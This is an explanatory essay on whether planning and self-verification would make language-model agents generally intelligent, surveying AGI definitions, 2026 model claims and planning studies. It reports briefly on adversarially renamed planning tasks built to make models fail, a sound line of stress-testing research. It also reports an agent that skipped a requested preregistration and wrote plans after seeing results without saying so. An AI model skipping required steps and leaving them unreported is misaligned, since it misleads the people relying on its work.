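# Whether planning and self-verification are enough for general intelligence, and what AI agents still lack when they work alone

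## The claim, and what counts as general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of mental work. Unlike a chess program, which beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else, an AGI could also prepare a tax return, write a grant application and do a job its makers never had in mind. Several companies, including OpenAI, say they aim to build one, and people have argued since at least 2023 about whether the systems on sale already qualify.

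Many researchers and companies hold that language models would become generally intelligent if they could also learn from experience, plan and check their own work. Others hold that the harder problem is execution, which means completing a long job correctly every time without supervision. The two camps disagree about facts, but they also use "general intelligence" in different senses, and these disagreements can be hard to tell apart.

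### What an agent does when it books a trip

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and usually trained further to reason and follow instructions. By itself it only produces text. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web browser, reads the result and chooses again. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its tools, memory and checks, as well as its context, the text available to the model at a given moment. The choice of harness can make a large difference. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026).

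Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order, before or while acting. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests it with a small travel puzzle. A traveller has 14 days for three cities: four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. She must meet a friend in Bucharest between day 10 and day 14. The stays add up to 16 days, so each of the two travel days has to count for both cities. She takes only direct flights, which connect London with the other two cities but not those two with each other, so London has to come in the middle. If she began in Bucharest, she would be there on days 1 to 5, too early to meet her friend. She therefore spends days 1 to 7 in Reykjavik, 7 to 10 in London and 10 to 14 in Bucharest.

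After planning the trip, the agent still has to book it. Execution is carrying out the steps in the plan. This trip may take dozens of easy steps, such as opening the airline's site, picking the date, typing the passport number, paying, finding a hotel for the right nights, and paying again. Step accuracy is the probability that the agent carries out a single step correctly. If the agent picks the right day in the wrong month for the first flight and then books everything else around that date, the rest of the trip goes wrong too, even if the itinerary was good.

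After paying, the agent can reread the confirmation and compare it with the plan. This is self-verification, which means that a system checks its own output or progress without being told the right answer. A verifier is whatever accepts or rejects an output. It may be the same model, a second model or a few lines of software that compare two dates. Software can't determine whether this traveller will like the hotel, though. A judgement task is one that has no automatic check and needs an expert to assess the result.

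A system with continual learning makes lasting improvements from experience it gains after training. If the traveller said she hated her 6 a.m. departure, such a system would avoid flights that early a year later without a reminder. Many harnesses imitate this by saving notes and putting them back into the model's context. Hendrycks and colleagues consider heavy reliance on long contexts a workaround that hides a missing ability, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

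### Two claims about what is missing

The idea of a nearly complete machine missing a few parts goes back at least to March 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They described experiments with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and called it an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of an AGI system. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, replied the next day in a post carried by Communications of the ACM. He found the claim silly because it was so open to interpretation that a pocket calculator could also be called an early, incomplete AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) observes that the two sides largely agreed about what GPT-4 did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

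GPT-4 is long out of date, but "incomplete" proved a fertile word. If a system is incomplete, one can list what it lacks and set about supplying it. By 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues had a scored inventory, with "long-term memory storage", their term for the ability to keep learning new information, at zero. The sufficiency claim belongs to this line of thought. It is the claim that current models plus learning, planning and self-verification would amount to general intelligence. People seldom spell it out, but it needs four premises:

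1. Current models already have the knowledge and the single-step skill that general intelligence requires.
2. What they lack is learning from experience, planning and self-verification.
3. Developers can add each of these, by further training or through the harness.
4. A system with all of them could do what a capable person can do.

Company statements tend to cover only part of this. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026) that the company had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that "it is going to go to AGI". He expressed confidence in text models as the foundation but did not say which additions they need. The venture capital firm Sequoia comes closer to the full argument in an essay discussed below.

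The second premise assumes that models lack only the three named abilities. If they also lack something else, adding the three won't be enough. The execution claim holds that reliable unsupervised execution is a separate gap, and a harder one to close. An agent might solve the travel puzzle every time and be able to fill in any form, yet book the wrong month on one trip in twenty. It would still lack reliable execution despite having knowledge, skill and a good plan. A defender of the sufficiency claim will reply that self-verification is meant to catch such errors, so execution isn't a separate gap. That is a fair reply, but whether it succeeds is an empirical question that depends on how many errors the checking catches, and whether it catches them before the money is spent. One could also accept that the gap is separate but doubt that it is harder to close.

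The premise that a complete system "could do what a capable person can do" has a different weakness. A capable travel agent can make a correct booking under supervision, but she can also get through a week of bookings unsupervised. Whether that second ability is part of her intelligence or a separate virtue, like diligence, depends on how we define intelligence.

### Four definitions, and whether they require long unattended work

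OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. This definition requires finishing long tasks unattended. The word "autonomous" strongly implies this, and "work" also suggests it, since much of what employers pay for takes days or months. If the execution claim is right, a model with learning, planning and self-verification could still fall short of OpenAI's definition, and the sufficiency claim would be false by that standard.

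However, the charter sets no duration or permitted error rate, and its wording shifts easily when people restate it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gives the definition as "all" economically valuable work, a far higher bar than "most". OpenAI has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which drops autonomy. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that both versions have gaps. She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, law and what a society chooses to reward, and that "smarter" leaves open which humans, at what, and with which tools or memory. The question of tools and memory matters for agents because a harness can greatly improve a model's performance.

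Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI without reference to economics, as a system whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Ten abilities each count for 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since superseded more than once, scored 57%.

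A system could score 100% on this test without ever completing a long job alone. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation, and they use separate terms for an AI that can operate indefinitely by itself ("Self-Sustaining AI") and for one that makes human labour obsolete ("Replacement AI"). Planning is worth one point out of 100, and GPT-5 already earns it. A model answers the travel puzzle by writing out an itinerary, so it could earn that point without booking the trip.

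Their figures also allow a rough test of the sufficiency claim. GPT-5 fell 43 points short. Long-term memory storage, which includes continual learning, accounts for ten of those points, and planning for none. Self-verification isn't scored separately, but it could generously be credited with the four points GPT-5 lost for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. That leaves 29 points, most of them in working memory, vision, hearing and speed. So the claim also failed under this definition for the models of 2025, because they lacked some single-step skills, a problem unrelated to long tasks. Newer models may have closed much of that gap. Hendrycks and colleagues also concede that the equal weights are one choice among many.

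In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, defined AGI more narrowly, as an AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. This excludes physical work, dealings with other people, and most actual jobs, since computer tasks are only part of them. After using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch, he judged that it "almost" met this definition. He calls it Jagged AGI because it is still much worse than people at parts of many tasks.

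Mollick's definition doesn't specify how long a model must work unattended, and he treats running something independently as a further question. He told the model to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year while taking no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were funding or designing. For the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. Mollick, who grades business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get this one from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before the business could trade because he worried that it would take customers' money and deliver poor work. If AGI means consistently running a business alone, he wrote, "we are likely not there yet". The trial is therefore evidence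 that the model can plan a business, but it mostly didn't test whether the model can run one.

Another of his trials tests execution more directly. He asked for an original research paper and told the model to preregister its hypothesis and methods, that is, register them publicly before looking at the results. The model found a good question about company registration fees, gathered the data and wrote the analysis. It never preregistered anything, though it was capable of doing so. The plans stayed inside the project, and it wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. This is one user's experience with a handful of projects, so it can't establish a failure rate, but it does show how a system can look like an expert by Mollick's definition and still need somebody to check that it has done every step. The claim that planning and self-verification are enough is easier to defend under this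 definition than under OpenAI's charter, because a person may read the result and send it back.

The loosest of the four definitions comes from an investor, Sequoia Capital, whose essay *2026: This is AGI* describes AGI as "the ability to figure things out". The firm says it has no authority to propose a technical definition. The essay addresses founders, and Sequoia invests in companies like theirs, so one should read its optimism with that interest in mind. Its argument is close to the sufficiency claim. It says that figuring things out takes knowledge, which models get from their initial training; reasoning, which they got when developers let them compute for longer before answering; and iteration, the ability to try, fail and try again, which Sequoia credits to recent coding agents. The essay concludes that AGI is here because iteration has now joined the other two.

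Sequoia includes unattended work in its account of general intelligence, saying that generally intelligent people can work alone for hours, fixing their own mistakes and finding the next step, and that agents can too. Yet it also tells founders that their agents can "probably work reliably for ~30 minutes". Both statements might be true if an agent can run for hours but is reliable for only half an hour. In that case, "figuring things out" describes only the successful runs. In the essay's main example, an agent looks for someone to run a company's relations with outside developers. It stops relying on job titles, searches conference talks and social media, narrows the field to one candidate and drafts a message to her, all in 31 minutes. Sequoia offers this to illustrate the process and doesn't report how often such a search finds the right person. The example also ends before anyone has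 sent the message or made a hire.

Aguilera Briones generalises the point that one system can pass and fail at once by sorting definitions of general intelligence according to what they count as an achievement. Besides economic and psychometric definitions, he includes Google DeepMind's levels of performance and the researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. He then tests a strong claim against each family of definitions, namely that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He finds that the claim holds only under the performance-based definitions, and that the economic ones can't be applied without evidence that machines are replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts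 deserve less weight than the pattern. Evidence about what machines can do won't settle whether they are AGI for people who define it differently.

### The verdicts of 2026

The year's public argument began with an essay in *Nature* by Chen and colleagues, who argued that AGI had already arrived. Part of their evidence was success on the Turing test, in which a machine passes for human in conversation. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026) that the essay reaches its conclusion by redefining AGI. The term originally meant robust competence across many environments, including new ones, and a test score under controlled conditions can't establish that. They also argue that identical behaviour may come from different processes. Pigeons, for example, can learn to sort photographs with people in them from photographs without,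 including ones they have never seen, but few people would credit them with abstract thought.

Some of their supporting evidence is weak when applied to the agents of 2026. They cite 2023 studies of how much office work AI could take over and an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but neither is based on observations of current agents at work. Their conceptual point holds up better, because a benchmark average can be high while reliability, one of the properties they find missing, is poor.

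In the spring Brockman put himself at "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). He expected an AGI that would still be jagged, but able to do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. Mollick's definition is similar but sets a higher bar, because it requires doing the tasks as well as most experts. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had just told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. His standard was an agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, which then "kind of dies away", so it doesn't require sustained success. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

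OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that at the press briefing, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Forlini quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and reports that he had once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment but thought it had come in bits and pieces. He emphasized computer use, the model's ability to operate software as a person would. A video showed Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. Axios added that it remained to be seen how well the model would do such work in the real world without critical errors.

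When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), quoting the exchange from another outlet's report in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term. Information Age quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before the launch, and saying in the same conversation that it was "sort of" here. Huang then announced on social media that "AGI has arrived". Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave no definition or further evidence. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, so executives at both companies had a stake in the claim.

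Some people think AGI arrived years before that date. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He distinguishes generality from skill. A calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. If AGI requires only generality, planning and self-verification weren't needed to reach it. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI, had been using Astra and was less impressed. He thought it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and lacked a creative spark.

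The denials in September were of different kinds. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, made a prediction about single-step skill, telling Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Johnson rejected the claim, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles on which Astra got its most striking score, saw meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

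*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), written on the day of the launch, calls the model impressive and a genuine advance by multiple reports, and labels this reaction very tentative. Marcus, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he was pleased to see Astra build them. He denied that success on ARC-AGI proves general intelligence. He predicted that Astra would do best in domains where answers can be verified and would have "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world.

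Mollick's trials two months later, on a different company's model, give that prediction some support. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a gruelling literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into something fun that would teach people about poetry. The model had other agents go over every word and compare the claims with the sources, and Mollick's own cross-checks found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course website with tests, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each fault within minutes once he pointed it out, but it "did not notice any of these problems itself". He was unsure how much to blame the model's taste and how much to blame his own instructions. The checking worked for facts, which the agents could compare with sources, but not for judging whether the result was any good.

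## Planning

The sufficiency claim counts planning among the abilities that current models lack. Testing that requires a definition of a planning problem. Automated planning, a field decades older than language models, defines the simplest kind exactly. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to check what agents do.

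A planning task has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state s₀, a set of goal states G, and a transition function γ. The function γ(s, a) = s′ gives the state s′ that results from taking action a in state s, and is undefined if a is impossible in s. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold for it to be possible, and its effects are the facts it changes. A plan is a list of actions a₁, …, a_T. It is executable if each action's preconditions hold when the plan reaches it, and valid if it also ends in a goal state.

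In the travel puzzle, flying from London to Bucharest has the precondition that the traveller is in London and the effect that she is in Bucharest. An itinerary that sends her from Bucharest straight to Reykjavik fails at that step because there is no direct flight. A program can therefore check a plan easily by stepping through it and stopping at the first action whose preconditions don't hold. Finding a plan can be much harder, because the number of states grows very quickly with the number of objects. Three toy blocks on a table have 13 possible arrangements, while ten have nearly 59 million.

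### The Sussman anomaly

Those toy blocks make up Blocks World, the field's standard test problem. A hand moves one block at a time. It can put block x on block y only if nothing is on top of either. The table always has room for another block.

In the 1970s Gerald Sussman described a three-block problem that many planners of the time failed to solve. Block C sits on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. It seems natural to treat these as two subgoals and solve them one after the other.

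Suppose the planner begins with "A on B". C is in the way, so it moves C to the table and puts A on B. Now it needs to put B on C, but A is on B. It has to take A off, which undoes the first subgoal, then put B on C and put A back on B, for a total of five moves.

Beginning with "B on C" is worse because it takes seven moves. The planner puts B on C in one move, but A is now at the bottom of a three-block tower. To put A on B, it takes off B, undoing its first move, then takes off C and places A on B. It must then remove A again, put B on C, and put A back on B.

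The shortest plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The first and last moves serve "A on B", and the second serves "B on C". A planner that must finish one subgoal before starting the other cannot find this plan. If it also cannot undo a finished subgoal, it finds no plan at all. With blocks, a bad order adds a few moves, but an agent that buys a non-refundable flight before checking the other two cities may not get a second try.

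### Choosing the best-looking step, or looking ahead

The same puzzle shows how a planner can go wrong by picking whichever step looks best now. The three legal first moves are C to the table, C onto B, and B onto C. A planner that counts finished subgoals will choose B onto C, because only that move achieves a subgoal immediately. But it is the worst of the three, since it leaves four more moves to make, compared with two after moving C to the table. Looking ahead means predicting the state each move would produce and the states that could follow. A planner that looks three moves ahead will find that it can finish the tower in that many moves only by starting with C to the table.

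In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that language models that reason step by step are in effect just picking the step that looks best at each point. They tested this on knowledge graphs, which are networks of people, places and other things linked by relations such as "was born in". To find the birthplace of a film's director, an agent starts at the film and follows links until it reaches the answer. The researchers always supplied a piece of the graph that contained a path to the answer, so missing information couldn't explain a failure. They kept the model and the agent the same and changed only how links were chosen.

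The study compared four ways of choosing which link to follow. Single-step choice takes the link with the highest score. Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores so far. Lookahead tries each option two steps deep and takes the one with the best predicted total. FLARE, the study's own method, simulates 16 possible futures before each decision, up to three steps deep, and has a language model compare whole paths. It uses the results to revalue the first step, takes that step, and plans again.

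| Way of choosing | Correct answers | Fell for a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The correct-answer column covers only ComplexWebQuestions, the hardest of three question sets, and averages over four models and two agent designs. The other columns pool all three sets. A trap is a first step that scores well but leads away from the answer, like putting B on C. Beam search chose traps more often than single-step choice did, because it still ranks paths by adding up scores that don't account for later steps. One early decision caused most of the damage. When the researchers forced a correct first step, the strategies they compared did about equally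 well, and when they forced the trap, all of them failed.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the problem can be arbitrarily bad. If option a has the higher score now but leads to nothing, while option b leads to a reward M, an agent that goes by the immediate score gets zero, however large M is. Beam search that keeps B paths fails in the same way if B + 1 decoys outscore the good option. One step of lookahead solves both cases, but any fixed depth can miss rewards that lie just beyond it. With a lookahead of k steps, the resulting loss over a task of H steps can reach ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ times the largest single reward.

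These proofs are sound for an agent that considers only the immediate score, and the paper mostly assumes that a language model chooses this way. But a model can look ahead by writing out what would happen after each option before it picks one. The graph experiments used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models from 2024, which had no special training for long reasoning. On ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores by typing commands, the paper compares FLARE with an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting. That agent succeeded 77.4% of the time, and FLARE 77.8%. Looking ahead clearly matters, but on this evidence a model can learn a good part of it in training and doesn't always need an external search program.

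### "LLMs can't plan"

The best-known case against language models as planners came from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his students. In 2023 his group published PlanBench, a set of planning problems whose solutions can be checked automatically. Its Blocks World tasks were small, with at most five blocks, and each could be solved in 16 steps or fewer. The models of the time produced plausible-looking plans that often failed the check.

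The models did even worse on renamed problems, in which the experimenter replaces words like "stack" and "block" with unrelated words or random strings but keeps the rules the same. Renaming makes no difference to a program that works from the rules, but a system that relies on remembering block puzzles, or on what the word "stack" suggests, can fail. Kambhampati's group took the drop in scores as a sign that models were retrieving plans that resembled the right one, without working out what each action would do.

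In a 2024 position paper, he and his colleagues argued that large language models (LLMs) can't plan but can help with planning in "LLM-Modulo frameworks". *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) describes the paper as holding that LLMs cannot produce correct plans by themselves because they have no internal model of the world, although they can supply useful suggestions. In the LLM-Modulo design, the model drafts a plan and an external checker, which has the rules, tests it. The system outputs a plan only after the checker accepts it. If step four tries to move a block that has another on top, for example, the checker rejects the plan and the model tries again with that criticism in its context.

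Having a checker test each plan against written rules guarantees that any plan it accepts is valid, but the model may never produce one, and somebody has to write the rules. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, measured how much this kind of loop helps. On Blocks World problems renamed with random English words, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 56% in a single attempt and 80% when it had up to three attempts with feedback from a checker. OpenAI's o4-mini improved only from 44% to 52%. The checker also has to be reliable. In experiments by Kambhampati's group, models that criticised their own plans made them worse.

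### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp report results in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) that are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't plan at all. They took eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocks World, lift control and delivery routes, and generated 45 new tasks of each kind so that the models couldn't have seen them. Some of the Blocks World tasks had 477 blocks. Each model got one attempt per task and no tools. For comparison, three conventional planning programs got 30 minutes per task. An independent checker tested every plan the models produced.

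| Planner | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random strings as names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (long-standing baseline) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Models improved at this quickly. GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed tasks, and GPT-5, released a few months later, solved 152. Renaming still lowers the score of every model that solved any of the original tasks, so they all get some help from the meaning of the words. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 Google model since added to the comparison, solved only 14 fewer tasks after the renaming and stayed within three tasks of the competition winner.

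The model sometimes recognised old puzzles in disguise. Its written reasoning shows that it regularly identified four of the eight kinds, including Blocks World, from their structure alone. Recall can't explain much of its performance on the other four, which it never identified and where it lost seven tasks in all, most of them in one kind.

Kambhampati's proposal has held up better than his slogan. When a conventional planner fails, it usually returns nothing, whereas a language model may return a plan that doesn't work. Corrêa and colleagues needed the external checker to tell which of the models' plans were valid. They also point out that conventional planners often take seconds on one processor core, while the models need clusters of specialised chips and use far more energy. These comparisons are about finding any valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues consider conventional planners still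 far ahead at finding the shortest one.

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the length of plans made by an earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro. The model had to find blocks in many towers and stack them in a given order. When each tower held one wanted block, the model could clear the towers independently. It solved about 58% of the tasks and found the shortest plan in 21%. The researchers then put two wanted blocks in each tower, so that the subgoals interfered as they do in Sussman's puzzle. The model solved the same share of tasks but found the shortest plan in only 10%, and its valid plans were 25% to 35% longer than the minimum. The researchers think the model has a good method for separate subgoals and falls back on a cruder one when it must interleave them.

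They also say the model follows the theoretical optimum with near-perfect precision, which is hard to reconcile with 21%. Their finding that it outperformed conventional planners on large problems is somewhat less convincing because those planners had a limit of 60 seconds. Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes and found much closer results.

Obadinma and Zhu then set a harder test than random names by training a small language model to invent names that would make a planner fail. DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of the Blocks World tasks with ordinary names and 33% with the invented ones. On a simpler task, fetching a key and opening a door, its score fell from 83% to 14%. The researchers used a conventional solver to confirm that every renamed task was still solvable.

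In a follow-up, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the strange names stood for. It usually could, and it planned well again once it had a translated version of the problem, but it often failed when it had to decipher the names and plan together. Few office tasks use deliberately misleading names, so the 33% result is weak evidence of ordinary performance. It does show how much planning still depends on wording, at least in DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, both models from 2025. None of these studies ran the same attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

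### Does planning need a learned model of the world?

In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that an agent plans with a world model, a learned component that predicts the state of the world after a given action. In the terms used above, the agent has to learn γ. It can then predict the results of different sequences of actions and carry out the one with the best predicted result. LeCun objects that language models lack such a component, whatever their test scores. They learn to predict words, and text leaves out most of what a child learns about the physical world by watching it. He would train systems on video and other sensory data to predict the important features of the next state rather than every pixel.

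One reply is that predicting words well can force a model to keep track of what the words describe. The planning results give this some support. Bohnet and colleagues found signs in Gemini's written reasoning that it was simulating the moves one by one, and it is hard to see how a model could solve hundreds of unfamiliar renamed tasks without doing something similar. The evidence from inside the networks is weaker. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the model's own stated verdicts. So the networks held some information about validity that their answers didn't reflect, though 66% is too low to suggest an accurate model of the task.

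These replies answer the claim that language models can't represent states at all, but not LeCun's main point. In every one of these problems, the prompt includes γ, the rules for what each action requires and changes, so the model only has to apply them. An agent is not given such rules for how a customer will react to a late delivery.

Much of how software and offices work is written down, however, and an agent at a computer can often observe a result that a robot would have to predict. For example, it can load a search page instead of predicting what the page will show. It does need to predict the results of actions it can't undo, such as paying. Anyone defending language models has to show that what the models learned from text is accurate enough for those predictions. LeCun's argument is therefore a stronger objection to planning for robots than to planning for office work, though it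 correctly identifies which actions are risky in office work too.

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to the situation he has in mind. A model has to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, using general knowledge to guess which pages lead towards the target. Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in fewer than 30% of the hard cases. Among open models without reasoning training, a test of world knowledge predicted success well. Reasoning models with similar knowledge had success rates that differed from theirs by up to 20 percentage points, which suggests that world knowledge and planning are partly separate skills. The models mostly began with a sensible strategy, but when it failed, they had trouble making a new one and went round in loops.

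### Present but uneven

An average score hides several weaknesses, including that difficulty with replanning. In the competition tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners to tighten nuts. It also solved 44 of 45 about making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu. But it solved only 16 of the 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, about half as many as Scorpion Maidu. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well where plans repeat the same pattern of actions.

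Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for some of this unevenness. They gave 1,040 planning questions to open models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and asked which statistical model best fitted the pattern of right and wrong answers. A model with two separate abilities fitted best. One is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The other is judging the problem as a whole: whether a state can be reached at all, and which facts must come true on the way to the goal. In their model, the chance of a correct answer is a product,

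p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the strengths of the two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much the question demands of each, and σ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the terms multiply, great strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but had little effect on the second. Giving the models files to record the states they had visited mostly didn't help either. If this were also true of the largest models, it would weaken the case that planning will improve with scale alone, but we can't tell from this study whether it is. The large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from small models.

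Recognising that a goal is out of reach is part of the second ability, and older models did it poorly. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included impossible tasks, such as a delivery to a city that had lost its only truck. Four older models, none trained for long reasoning, recognised the impossibility in 32 of 360 attempts. They almost never gave up on a solvable task. An agent that doesn't recognise an impossible task will keep working on it, and perhaps keep spending money.

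The same experiment shows that a model that can plan may not do so when it acts. At best, GPT-4o wrote a valid complete plan for 78% of the solvable tasks, but as an agent choosing one action at a time it succeeded in only 40%. It could have written the whole plan first and then followed it. It also seldom checked the current state before acting, although it could have asked for it at any time. GPT-4o is obsolete, and newer models reason before they act, so the size of that gap no longer applies. However, the looping that *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* found in GPT-5 and its contemporaries suggests that newer models still have a related weakness.

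In real work, unlike in Blocks World, a planner must first find out what actions are available. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests agents that have to search a very large collection of software tools and combine the right ones over many turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77% of the tasks right, and most other models scored below 60%. These scores are respectable for a hard test, but a business relying on the best model would still get wrong results on nearly a quarter of such tasks.

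None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, so they probably understate what the newest models can do. The best models tested already match specialized planning programs when someone has written down the rules, the starting point and the goal, so it is wrong to call planning "missing" in those cases. Their planning is less dependable when subgoals interfere, when a first plan fails, or when nobody has listed the possible actions. The second premise of the sufficiency claim therefore needs a narrower wording. Its defenders can't expect a large gain from adding planning, because models already have much of that ability, but they can hope for a gain from making it more consistent. External checkers help with that in Blocks World, where the rules fit on a page, but for most office work somebody would have to write the rules first.

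## Self-verification

A model that makes many mistakes can still be useful if it can tell which of its answers are wrong. In Blocks World, an external program checked the answers using rules somebody had written down. With self-verification, the model checks its own answers. The claim that planning and self-verification are enough for general intelligence depends heavily on this ability, which is supposed to keep ordinary mistakes from ruining a long task. Self-verification helps most when checking an answer is easier than producing one and the model doesn't repeat its original mistake while checking.

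### Why checking can be easier than producing

A Sudoku puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid, divided into nine three-by-three boxes, with some digits already filled in. The solver fills in the rest so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A hard puzzle can take an hour of trial and error. But even a child who couldn't solve it can check a filled grid by looking for repeats in the 27 rows, columns and boxes and making sure the starting digits are still there.

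Formal proofs have the same property on a larger scale. Mathematicians write every step in a language with exact rules, such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. This checking is mechanical, even for a proof that mathematicians may have spent decades searching for.

A research direction has no such test. A supervisor can look for obvious faults in a student's idea, such as repeating an experiment somebody has already done, but she usually finds out whether the idea was good after the student has spent years on it. A business plan can be partly checked. Anyone can confirm that the costs add up and the sources support its claims, but whether customers will pay depends on things that haven't happened yet.

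Checking from memory is no easier than answering from memory. If a model has learned the wrong birth year for a poet, it will write that year in a biography and probably confirm it when asked to check. To find the error, it would have to look the year up.

### How accurate the accepted answers are

Three numbers determine how much a check helps. Let p be the generator's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. Let t be the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Out of all answers, p·t are right and pass, while (1 − p)·f are wrong and pass anyway. The accuracy of the accepted answers is therefore

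p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

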